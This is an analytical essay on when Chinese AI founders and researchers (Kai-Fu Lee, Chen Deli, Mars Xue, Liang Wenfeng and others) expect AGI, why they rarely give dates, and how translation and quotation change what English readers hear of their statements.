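01.AI was already giving up on AGI when Lee made his forecast. According to a Chinese transcript of a May 2024 briefing, his colleague Huang Wenhao told journalists that the company's mission was to pursue AGI and make it accessible to everyone, and that it would keep building larger models. By December Lee was telling TMTPost that 01.AI's researchers must not run over-ambitious AGI experiments. In his article he predicted that founders would turn from the AGI "arms race" to lighter and cheaper models, which might never win a Nobel Prize but would make everyday applications affordable.

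About five weeks after the conference, he confirmed that 01.AI would stop training very large models and that most of the team was moving to Alibaba, with which 01.AI had set up a joint laboratory. According to the headline of Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), the company would also no longer pursue AGI.

Lee didn't plan to build AGI himself. He told People's Daily that OpenAI's path was not feasible for China, which had between a third and a fiftieth of the resources. His date is therefore probably a forecast of when an American laboratory will reach AGI. A founder who is still trying to build AGI would be predicting when his own company will succeed, and investors and staff could hold the date against him if he missed it.

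In the People's Daily interview, Lee also said that the ability of large language models to learn new things by themselves "gives us hope" of reaching AGI "within the coming decade". He defined AGI as AI that is overall smarter than any human being. He spoke of ChatGPT's launch as two years in the past and of 2025 as a year to look forward to, so the interview probably dates from early 2025, and the decade would end in early 2035. This is compatible with his earlier forecast of 2030, since "within" a decade includes that year. He had also raised the standard for AGI, which he had earlier described as an AI that can do more things than people.

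The seven years in Sun's headline are different from the seven years Lee mentioned in this interview, which referred to China catching up. Lee said that China had been "easily seven years behind" when ChatGPT appeared and was now about six months behind.

Since then he has talked more about business than about AGI. In a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, he said that American companies were betting on AGI in the hope that the winner takes everything, and that 01.AI built its products on other companies' open-source models. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026) records a February 2026 broadcast that called 2026 the "Year Zero" for companies deploying teams of AI agents, which is a claim about adoption rather than AGI.

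According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he said while promoting a new book in August 2026 that AI beats people wherever there is data but has no "right brain", meaning intuition and creativity. He thought AI models could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT. The article gives no date for AGI. An AI lacking intuition and creativity could still meet Lee's December 2024 description, because it would do more things than people without doing everything. It would fail Tang Jie's relativity test, so the two men could disagree about whether AGI has arrived by 2030 even if they agree about what AI can do then.

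### Eighteen months to level four

Jiang Daxin of StepFun and Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation startup Shengshu AI, joined Yang Zhilin on stage at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference in September 2024. The moderator was Zhang Peng of the technology community Founder Park, not the Zhipu chief executive of the same name. He asked what had changed in the past 18 months and what to expect in the next 18.

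Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* has an English transcript. Zhu used a scale of five levels, which resembles one that OpenAI had adopted that year:

- L1 is a chatbot.
- L2 can reason through complex problems.
- L3 is an agent that acts on the physical world.
- L4 can discover and create new knowledge.
- L5 can organise and coordinate large systems.

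He thought AI was in the early part of L2. According to the introduction to the transcript, he believed a breakthrough to L4 could come within 18 months and that many predictions about AI were too conservative. The 18 months ended in March 2026, the earliest date in this group and the only one that has passed.

Whether Zhu was right depends on how broad the breakthrough had to be. He said each level has a narrow form, for particular tasks, and a general one. An AI that found something new in one branch of mathematics might count as narrow L4, while general L4 would mean an AI that could make discoveries in most fields, which is close to AGI or beyond it. He seems to have said only that a breakthrough could happen, so even a clear failure to reach L4 would not quite prove him wrong.

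Jiang gave no number. He divided the path to AGI into three phases: simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it. For each he named a breakthrough from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o combined text, images and sound in one model, version 12 of Tesla's driving software converted sensor input directly into steering and braking, and o1 reasoned slowly and deliberately. If all three phases can advance in the same year, they are more like separate research areas than a sequence, and progress in them gives little indication of how much of the path remains. Liang's staircase is easier to test because its steps have a fixed order.

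### MiniMax's definition "from day one"

Mars Xue (Xue Zizhao), a vice-president of MiniMax, told the Shanghai Forum, which Fudan University hosts, that the company had "from day one" defined AGI as an agent capable of passing generalised Turing tests (Xue 2026, *SHF2026|Mars Xue*). The forum's website dates the text to July 2026, but Xue probably spoke in April, because he mentioned meeting someone "last month" at Nvidia's GTC conference, which takes place in March. The organisers edited the text from a recording, and Xue did not review it.

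In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Xue's generalised version covers every medium in which people communicate, which is why MiniMax builds separate models for language, video and audio. Passing this test is different from meeting the ordinary definition of AGI, since a machine could seem human on a video call but be useless at accounting, while one that excelled at accounting might fail the test by answering too fast. If Yan Junjie had Xue's definition in mind when he gave up his salary until AGI, people could at least argue about whether the condition had been met.

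Xue also used the five-level scale. He said models reached L2 in 2025 and were quickly approaching L3 in several fields in 2026, with coding the closest. His L3 is looser than Zhu's because it requires an agent to plan and finish a task but not to act on the physical world. He spoke about a month after Zhu's 18 months ran out, and by his account AI had not yet fully reached L3, let alone L4. He gave no years for L4 or L5.

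Xue did expect a change in office work, such as making presentations, in the next one to two years, similar to what had happened in coding. Models already help to write the code for their successors, and he thought that coding had passed a threshold at the end of 2025, after which this feedback sped up progress. He thought models would quickly reach the level of top professionals wherever the context of a task is online.

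This forecast runs until about April 2028, and if it came true for most office work, that would be close to AGI in the ordinary sense. But Xue may have meant only that the feedback will have started by then. He also assumed that the necessary context is online. A month later, Liang told investors that AI lacked this context. If Liang is right, Xue's forecast might not cover a large part of office work.

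### What MiniMax told the stock exchange

MiniMax has described itself to investors as an AGI company. A company profile that Caproasia reprinted calls it "a leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company", and EqualOcean reported that it was positioning itself as the first globally oriented AGI company to go public. The financial part of its draft listing document instead describes it as "a global AI foundation model company". MiniMax already had several foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that many products can use.

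The draft is on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure site. Its 14-page definitions section has no entry for AGI. The separate glossary of technical terms probably has none either, because its first entry is "AI" and AGI would come before that alphabetically, although the list isn't strictly alphabetical.

Investors could therefore buy into an "AGI company" without a formal definition of AGI. The Hong Kong offer aimed to raise up to HK$4.2 billion, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). At the end of May 2026, MiniMax began preparing for a mainland listing, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), which will give it another chance to define the term.

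### Chen Deli on the next twenty years of work

DeepSeek's most specific public timeline since Liang's 2024 interview came from Chen Deli, a researcher who joined from Tencent in 2023 and worked on DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models. He spoke on 7 November 2025 at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he shared a stage with the founders of five other Hangzhou technology firms.

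Chen was asked about DeepSeek's global success and how its open-source approach would encourage progress in AI, according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) has the fullest English version of his much broader answer, which described three periods and the part technology companies should play in each.

| Period | What Chen expected | The companies' part | Counted from November 2025 |
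| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next three to five years | A "honeymoon" in which people and AI achieve more together | Evangelists who spread the technology | Until 2028 to 2030 |
| Five to ten years | AI begins to replace some jobs | Whistle-blowers who warn which jobs are at risk | 2030 to 2035 |
| Ten to twenty years | AI may replace human labour widely | Guardians who protect people and help rebuild society | 2035 to 2045 |

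English reports of the last period differ: TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* has "most human work", while the Reuters report has "the rest of work humans perform". TMTPost's wording is closer to the Chinese quotation in Tech Buzz China's *CHEN Deli (陈德立)* (2026), which is that AI "也许会取代绝大多数工作" (will perhaps replace the vast majority of jobs).

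Chen argued that this revolution differs from earlier ones because machines used to be tools of human intelligence, whereas AI could become a separate intelligence and might surpass people. He doubted that it would create enough new jobs to replace those it took. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, noted that Chen had raised a topic Beijing has spent years trying to suppress. He was therefore probably not saying what his hosts wanted to hear, which makes it more likely that he meant it.

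If AI replaces the vast majority of jobs by 2045, as Chen forecasts, it will presumably have reached AGI in the ordinary sense by then. Companies take time to adopt a technology, so AGI would come before the job losses. For example, the losses might come in 2040. AGI would then have arrived in 2038 if companies needed two years to reorganise, or in 2028 if they needed twelve. Chen's forecast therefore gives a rough latest date for AGI but no earliest date, and it is consistent with all three of Liang's guesses from 2024.

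Even the latest date is uncertain, because jobs can disappear without AGI. Lee told People's Daily that AI could make a lawyer five to ten times as productive. At five times, if demand for legal work stayed the same, four out of five lawyers would lose their jobs, although AI still couldn't do the fifth lawyer's work. AGI could also exist for years while nursing and teaching jobs survive, because Lee expects people to keep preferring humans in those roles.

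The forecast also depends on robots, since the vast majority of jobs must include many physical ones. On the same stage, Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, said that robotics had bottlenecks in both models and data, and that almost everything about collecting and using the data was still experimental. If robots are slow to arrive, AGI could reach offices long before the end of Chen's last period.

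### Who gives numbers

| Speaker | Occasion | Number | What it refers to | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu Jun, Shengshu AI | Panel on the next 18 months, September 2024 | 18 months | A breakthrough to L4, AI that creates new knowledge | March 2026 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Question about o1 and AGI, December 2024 | Around 2030 | AGI, able to do more than people but perhaps not everything | End of 2030 or 2031 |
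| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Interview about the new era of AI, early 2025 | Within a decade | AGI, overall smarter than any human being | Early 2035 |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | Question about open source, November 2025 | Ten to twenty years | AI replacing most jobs | November 2045 |
| Mars Xue, MiniMax | Speech, probably April 2026 | One to two years | AI speeding up its own progress in office work | April 2028 |

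Lee is the only one of the four who put a number on AGI itself, and his career differs from the others'. He has worked on AI for over forty years, invests in technology companies and in 2018 wrote a book comparing American and Chinese AI, so making predictions in public is part of his job. He was also leaving the race to build the largest models. Chen and Xue both work for companies that train such models, and Chen helped to build DeepSeek's, so having less at stake may not explain why people give dates.

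Rank may matter more, since Chen, Xue and Zhu are not chief executives, and a wrong forecast from any of them would embarrass their companies less than a chief executive's would. But Liang and Yang were running their companies and still trying to build AGI when they gave numbers in 2024. The audience doesn't explain much either. All four spoke in public, to business people, academics, officials or newspaper readers, while Liang gave no date for AGI in a private meeting with investors.

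Four people are too few to separate these explanations, and their numbers measure different things. Lee's stake in AGI and the technology were changing at the same time, so nobody can tell which affected his willingness to name a year. The sample is also less representative because journalists are unlikely to report on a researcher who tells a conference that nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

The comparison also lacks numerical forecasts from Wang Xiaochuan and Yan Junjie. Wang's company, Baichuan, has left the race too, so his case would help test whether leaving makes founders more willing to give dates. Yan still wants to build AGI, so his case would help test whether founders with that goal are less willing. A number from either of them in an interview could change the pattern.

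## Why Chinese founders seldom give dates

The leaders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax often talk about AGI but seldom say what year they expect it. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, wrote that Chinese technology leaders don't give the "shockingly fast timelines" that their American counterparts do. His American examples include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chen Deli of DeepSeek also forecast job losses, but over ten to twenty years.

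### Is the scarcity real?

Founders who seldom speak in public have few chances to name a year. If each long interview had a one-in-five chance of producing a date (a made-up figure), a founder would have about an even chance of giving none in three interviews, but only about a 1 in 800 chance of giving none in thirty. Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin have probably given closer to three, and Zhipu's Tang Jie and Zhang Peng closer to thirty, so the lack of dates from Zhipu is better evidence of reluctance than the lack of dates from Liang or Yang.

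Interviewers also seldom ask for dates. Waves asked Liang in 2024 how long AGI would take, and he gave three numbers. That same year, a journalist asked Yang how far off it was, and he said it was still early. An investor asked Liang in 2026, but he answered a different question.

Chinese AI enthusiasts may not be very curious about their own founders' forecasts either. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a community website whose reading lists and recommended talks come mostly from Silicon Valley. The highest-placed person based in China in the site's ranking of AI leaders is Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, at ninth.

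English-language searches miss some statements. Chan quotes Zhang Peng and MiniMax's Yan Junjie from Chinese podcasts that few foreigners would come across. But reporters tend to translate bold dates first and rarely cover "it's hard to say", so the missing statements probably include more refusals to give a date than forecasts.

American leaders also give fewer precise dates than their reputation suggests. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, using similar definitions of AGI. It shows thirteen people, none of them a Chinese founder, and only two of them, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had run a leading laboratory. According to the article, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and generally don't update the ones they do make.

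Some well-known American forecasts are very vague. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman said in September 2024 that superintelligence was "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. A month later Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. His forecast is no easier to check than Liang's "two, five or ten years".

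A fair comparison would count how often leaders in each country answer the same question with a date. Wasil and Durgin (2024) came closest in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which compiles public statements from both countries. They started with the Chinese term for AGI, used it to find related terms, and preferred existing English translations when available. But they looked for statements about extreme risks, mainly from officials, senior academics and others who might advise governments, and did not count timelines. They describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive.

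One joint statement in their collection does give a time horizon. In 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, warned of catastrophic risks from AI "within our lifetimes", so this horizon isn't unique to people in China. Liang used almost the same phrase that July.

The contrast therefore looks smaller than the headlines suggest, but it is probably real. Amodei and Hassabis have said when they expect AGI often enough for a tracker to plot their answers over time, and no founder of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax is known to have done so as often.

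### Research without a schedule

Founders may doubt that anyone can predict when research will succeed. Liang called the search for continual learning a lucky dip, and Tang wrote in January 2026 that nobody could yet describe the path to AGI. Other Chinese experts seem to share this doubt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

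China also funds language models while pursuing other routes to AGI, including some that imitate the brain, according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A forecaster who doesn't know which route will work has to allow for all of them, which widens his range of dates.

Uncertainty alone can't explain a difference between Chinese and American founders, because researchers in both countries face the same technical unknowns. Founders who are uncertain could still give a wide range of dates. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, years before anyone had built a large language model. Tang said a new paradigm would emerge in 2026, although he thought nobody knew the path to AGI.

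The view that AGI is a gradual process is also a weak explanation for the lack of dates. Yang calls AGI a direction, and Liang says progress has no critical point. Hassabis also seemed to describe a gradual process when he said in 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", but he still named a year.

Even executives who set a clear threshold for AGI don't always give a date. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Later that year he said the industry regarded AGI as a certainty, but he names no year in the passage Chan quotes.

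### What researchers educated in Asia expect

Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, are the best evidence against one possible explanation, that Chinese founders give no dates because they expect AGI much later than Americans do and don't want to sound pessimistic.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. Respondents gave either probabilities for particular years or years for particular probabilities, and Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one forecast.

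| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Regional result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, published 2017 | 352 | 2061 | Asia 30 years, North America 74 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Asia significantly sooner than North America |
| October 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 2047 | Asia about 11 years sooner than everyone else |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | None in press coverage |

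The 2016 gap of 44 years is now mainly of historical interest because that survey was small and predates ChatGPT and nearly all the startups discussed here. The 2023 survey is more useful. Its regional comparison covers 624 people who took their first degree in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Grace and colleagues report the 11-year difference but not a median year for each region. A rough calculation from the overall figure would put the Asian group at about 2040 and everyone else at about 2051.

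The newest survey can't yet show whether the gap has lasted. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the overall forecast of 2042 with no regional breakdown. It also reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the researchers sampled from.

The survey's "Asia" group covers people who studied anywhere in Asia, wherever they work now. Yang would count because he studied at Tsinghua, but so would a graduate of an Indian university who now works at OpenAI. Researchers based in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. How the question was asked mattered more than the region. In 2023, respondents asked to name years for fixed probabilities gave a 50% date 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

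Still, in all three surveys that report a regional difference, researchers who studied in Asia gave shorter timelines than their Western peers. If Chinese founders think like these researchers, they also expect AGI sooner but do not say so publicly.

Grace and colleagues' survey also shows that researchers can answer such questions when promised anonymity. Even the timing question that people skipped most often got an answer from about 90% of those who saw it. The 15% who took part may have been unusually willing to guess, and each received $50. But the results suggest that founders avoid giving dates more because of the risks of speaking under their own names than because they can't form an estimate.

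### Dependence on other people's chips

A Chinese founder who gave a date would be making a promise that partly depends on Washington, Nvidia and Huawei. The chip shortage makes planning hard, and it worried Liang's investors. According to ChinaTalk, training on Chinese processors drew more questions than any other subject at the meeting. Liang said Huawei had allotted DeepSeek fewer chips than it sold to larger internet companies, but that DeepSeek could obtain "some noncompliant chips".

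The scarcity may also affect what founders want to believe. ChinaTalk suggests that those behind in a race have reason to hope it is far from over. This would lead Chinese founders to favour longer timelines, although the survey results don't support that.

But Liang did give a date for the chip shortage, which he doubted would still limit production in five years. Continual learning was the part of the path he could not date, and he said research on it used few chips. He had also given his three numbers in 2024, when American export controls were already in force and, he said, were DeepSeek's main obstacle.

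A shortage of chips explains why a founder might not say when his own company will build AGI, but not why he gives no date for anyone else. He can still predict when another company will build it, as Kai-Fu Lee did.

In *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate, ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that China gained more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but that they were spread across small clusters that often sat idle. On this view, China lacked investors who believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place.

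### Money and DeepSeek's pitch

Investors may reward early dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* claims that changes in AI leaders' predictions often reflect funding cycles and competition. The dates alone can't prove this, since people may also revise a forecast when they learn something new. FutureSearch found that everyone in its tracker who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including several people who had no AI lab to fund. It attributes the shift to rapid progress at Anthropic.

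If founders do use dates to raise money, Chinese founders had less reason to give them in the early years. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and other startups depended on investors who, Liang complained, wanted quick returns. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, so a founder's prediction that AGI was three years away would not have impressed him. In February 2025 Zhu said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

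State funders were no less cautious. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan (about US$140 billion) of support over five years, but this was for the whole AI industry, from chips to robotics, and ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that state banks prefer mature technologies.

By 2026 private money was plentiful, and founders could raise it without predicting when AGI would arrive. Moonshot's valuation rose from about US$8 billion to US$50 billion in roughly six months, according to Caixin Global, although Yang had stopped naming years. Caixin reports that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, investors paid less attention to user numbers and more to what a company's best models could do. Investors can test a model themselves, so they may feel less need for a forecast.

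DeepSeek's investor meeting in May 2026 is a more direct test of whether founders give dates mainly to raise money. Liang was privately seeking a reported 50 billion yuan, so if they did, one would expect him to give a date there. An investor asked for one, and Liang gave none.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the lack of a date should change anyone's mind. Suppose a founder who uses dates to raise money would give one in such a meeting 70% of the time, and any other founder 20% of the time. Someone who started with a 50% probability that Liang uses dates this way should lower it to about 27% after learning that he gave none, which is a substantial change but far from proof that he doesn't.

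Liang's case may also be a poor guide to other founders. He was already rich, had paid for DeepSeek himself and could choose his investors, who were about to buy in and perhaps needed no persuading. He promised them that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI if its team stayed together, which may have served the same purpose as a date without the risk of missing it. The transcript is also unconfirmed and doesn't include anything he may have told investors over dinner.

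Yang's record points the other way, since he gave his one fairly clear date during a funding round. But the interviewer had suggested the period, so this evidence is also weak. A proper test would need transcripts of American founders' private pitches, and none have leaked in comparable detail.

### Hong Kong's rules on forecasts

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have been preparing to follow. The exchange's Listing Rules make it burdensome to publish a profit forecast, which they define as any statement that puts a figure on future profits or losses, whether explicitly or by implication. "Our loss will be half of last year's" counts because readers can work out the figure.

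A company that includes a profit forecast in its listing document must state the assumptions behind it. Accountants must report on its accounting policies and calculations, and the sponsor (the bank or adviser that brings the company to market) must confirm that the directors made the forecast after careful enquiry.

A date for AGI, such as "We expect AGI in 2029", isn't a profit forecast unless it comes with a figure for profit. But the rules also bar a listed company's announcements from presenting favourable possibilities as certain or as more likely than they are, and from giving projections without enough explanation. Hong Kong's securities law adds penalties for people who knowingly or carelessly give out false or misleading information that may lead others to trade. An honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't automatically misleading, but the founder might have to show what he based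 it on.

A cautious lawyer would remove an AGI date from a prospectus because it adds risk and the rules don't require it. This is consistent with the listing documents, in which MiniMax called itself an AGI company, apparently without defining the term, and with Zhipu's share placement, where the date was about how soon the company would spend the money.

But the rules don't explain well why founders avoid dates in interviews and speeches. Liang and Yang grew vaguer in 2024 and 2025, before either was known to be close to listing. Tang kept making dated claims after Zhipu listed, including his forecast of a new paradigm in 2026 and his hint that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Fable before early 2027. Legal caution didn't prevent those remarks, so it can't be the main reason he has never dated AGI. Legal caution may matter more for Yang, since Moonshot's confidential filing gave him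 a new reason to be careful in 2026.

### What Beijing rewards

Official policy gives founders little reason to talk about when AGI will arrive. The government's "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI, Chan notes. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, used the phrase 通用人工智能, but People's Daily later explained it as AI that can handle many kinds of task, unlike specialised AI. The industry ministry listed "AGI" beside the Metaverse as a funding topic, but according to ChinaTalk's debate, the projects it described were data centres with only 1,024 processors.

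Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not blindly follow trends or join in unrestrained international competition. A founder who publicly predicted AGI in 2029 would sound as if he were joining the competition that Ding rejected. The prediction would also raise the prospect of mass unemployment, which officials prefer not to discuss.

The state doesn't seem to punish founders for talking about AGI. Yan Junjie met Premier Li Qiang a few weeks after MiniMax listed, and Liang met Xi Jinping in 2025, after telling Waves that DeepSeek's destination was AGI. Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei have institutes with 通用人工智能 in their names. People's Daily even published a dated forecast, Lee's remark about AGI "within the coming decade", which it probably wouldn't have done if dates were banned.

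Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to speak about their own field where the leadership has not settled on a position, and that what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think. Founders with government customers and pending listings may have less freedom than professors, but policy on the subject they are discussing is still vague.

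The stronger explanation is that Chinese founders gain nothing politically by giving a date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how American companies use the prospect of early AGI, and of China getting there first, to argue for new power plants, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data. A short timeline makes those requests sound urgent. Chinese founders are more likely to win official support by showing that factories and hospitals use their models. If a missed date would embarrass them and an accurate one would bring them little, it makes sense to say nothing, even if they have a date in mind.

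Temperament may also contribute. Feng (2026) reports that Liang repeatedly called restraint a core part of DeepSeek's vision, and that this appealed to many Chinese readers, whose culture traditionally values humility. But the role of culture is easy to overstate. Lee and Zhu Jun gave numbers in front of Chinese audiences, and Tang makes bold forecasts about the current year.

A date can also help lower expectations. Robin Li predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was forecasting 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a blog's copy of a CNBC report. Li has also said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Baidu sells applications, so a distant date supports his argument for using the AI that already exists. Lee, whose company had also turned to applications,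 gave an earlier date but wasn't promising to build AGI himself either.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state are trying to reach AGI first. If they are, some founders might be deliberately withholding dates, but otherwise the lack of dates needs little explanation.

Chan thinks Beijing isn't racing, and he lists signs that would change his mind: importing as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, taking over private data centres to pool their computing power, and keeping its best models secret. In early 2026 Beijing was instead limiting chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, leaving data centres with their owners and encouraging companies to publish their models. ChinaTalk also judged the sceptic the winner of its debate, based on the evidence of early 2025. It found no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon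 and no central programme to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further and argue that American companies are racing each other and using China as the justification.

The opposing view is that Beijing wants AGI as well as widespread use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty. But Wu runs Alibaba, a private company that sells computing power, so his speech is much better evidence of the company's plans than of the Politburo's.

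Part of the disagreement comes from how people read the same documents. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* says that China announced in its 2017 AI plan that it intended to create AGI. Chan finds only one passing mention of the term in that plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. CSET also examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but it found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. Both accounts may be accurate, because scientists can pursue AGI seriously without the government making it a priority.

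Few analysts doubt that Liang, Yang and Tang want to build AGI, but they disagree more sharply about what the state wants. ChinaTalk concluded that "Is China racing?" is a misleading question because founders, officials and investors want different things.

The evidence may also be getting old. In June 2026 CNBC described a shift towards the American path and pointed to Tencent, which had appointed as chief AI scientist a former OpenAI researcher who wants to build AGI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen experts that September and recalled that several specialists had "for a long time" insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is near. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories felt no official pressure to stop publishing their models, even as news reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions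 on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would change one of the signs on Chan's list.

A founder can also race to build AGI without predicting when it will arrive. Liang was in a hurry to buy chips but would not tell his investors when he expected AGI.

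## How translation and quotation change what English readers hear

The founders rarely give dates, so English readers know their timelines mostly from a few sentences, which usually pass through several people first. A reporter interviews the founder, or someone records him. An editor or a program turns the speech into readable Chinese. A translator puts it into English, another reporter picks out a few lines, and someone writes a headline.

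TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) is several steps removed from Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors. It drew on a report by the Chinese site IT Home, which had used a leaked record of the meeting that software had transcribed and an AI had tidied. The headline still fits that record well, so a long chain of sources doesn't always distort. The article also acknowledges the circulated transcript and writes that Liang "reportedly" made his remarks, but anyone who repeats only the headline leaves out both warnings.

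Transcription loses tone and introduces errors in names, and editing removes hesitation. Translation can change how sure a speaker sounds, and an excerpt often omits the question. A headline has room for one claim, and the speaker may not have made it. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), an English version of Liang's 2024 interview, has "We're done following" in quotation marks in its title, but Liang doesn't say this anywhere in the translation. The closest he comes is saying that Chinese AI cannot remain a follower forever, and that China always will be one if nothing changes. The headline makes it sound as if he had already solved the problem he was describing.

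A founder's statements can also change before anyone translates them. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, published a bilingual version of a Chinese article about the investor meeting. Its introduction reports that DeepSeek's fundraising broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". In 2024 he told Waves only that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, and in the leaked record he says DeepSeek has always sold its technology without making that the goal. He may have stated the principle elsewhere, but on this evidence a short-term plan had become a principle.

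### One answer, two translations

Liang told Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years. Both full English translations of the interview include the answer.

| Part of the answer | Chinese | Word for word | ChinaTalk | The China Academy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The numbers | 可能是 2 年、5 年或者 10 年 | Possibly two years, five years or ten years | "It could be two, five, or ten years" | "It could take two years, five years, or ten years" |
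| The link | 总之 | In any case | "in any case" | "but" |
| The lifetime | 会在我们有生之年实现 | Will be achieved within our lifetime | "it will happen in our lifetimes" | "it will happen within our lifetime" |

Both translators use "could" for the three numbers and "will" for the lifetime, so an English reader can tell that Liang was surer of the lifetime claim. One translator links the two with "in any case", which shows that the lifetime claim doesn't depend on the numbers. The other uses "but", which sounds more like reassurance after a vague guess.

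Neither translator made Liang sound more certain than he was. The Chinese 会 is an ordinary "will". He used a stronger expression with investors in 2026, when he said that if his team stayed together it would "certainly manage to build AGI" (一定能做成 AGI). Translating his prediction about AGI in our lifetime with "will definitely" would mix up the two statements.

The translations differ more in the sentence before the question about AGI, where Liang says that OpenAI is not a god. ChinaTalk then has "won't necessarily always be at the forefront", while The China Academy has "they can't lead forever". A Chinese repost of the Waves interview uses the remark as its headline, 不可能一直冲在前面 (cannot possibly always be out in front). The China Academy's smoother translation is closer to the Chinese, and ChinaTalk's more literal one makes Liang sound too cautious.

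Both versions keep Liang's admission that DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap. The China Academy rearranged his three bets into a numbered list and described natural language as "fundamental to human-like intelligence", while ChinaTalk only names it as the third bet. The added words present a conjecture Liang made about language in 2023 as a settled belief, and place it in the wrong year. The numbered list also drops his qualification that multimodality "might" be necessary for AGI. On mathematics and code, though, The China Academy is more cautious, saying that self-learning "could" lead to high intelligence where ChinaTalk has "can".

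ChinaTalk also inserts its own comments into the interview. Liang's answer about how a young researcher invented a new form of attention contains a long bracketed remark, beginning "Jordan:", that compares the story to the work of an early OpenAI researcher. If someone copied the paragraph and removed the bracket marks, Liang would appear to make the comparison himself. ChinaTalk's translation of the AGI-Next panel includes a note that the bracketed comments are its own, but readers who see only a copied paragraph would miss the note.

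### Who asked, and when

The interviewer's name changes between versions. The outlet is called 暗涌 (Anyong), or Waves in English. In the English translation of Yu's 2023 interview, the interviewer is "DarkWaves". The China Academy credits the article to "An Yong", as if that were a person. ChinaTalk uses "Waves" nearly throughout but attributes one question near the end to "An Yong". A reader could easily believe that Liang had given separate interviews to three people.

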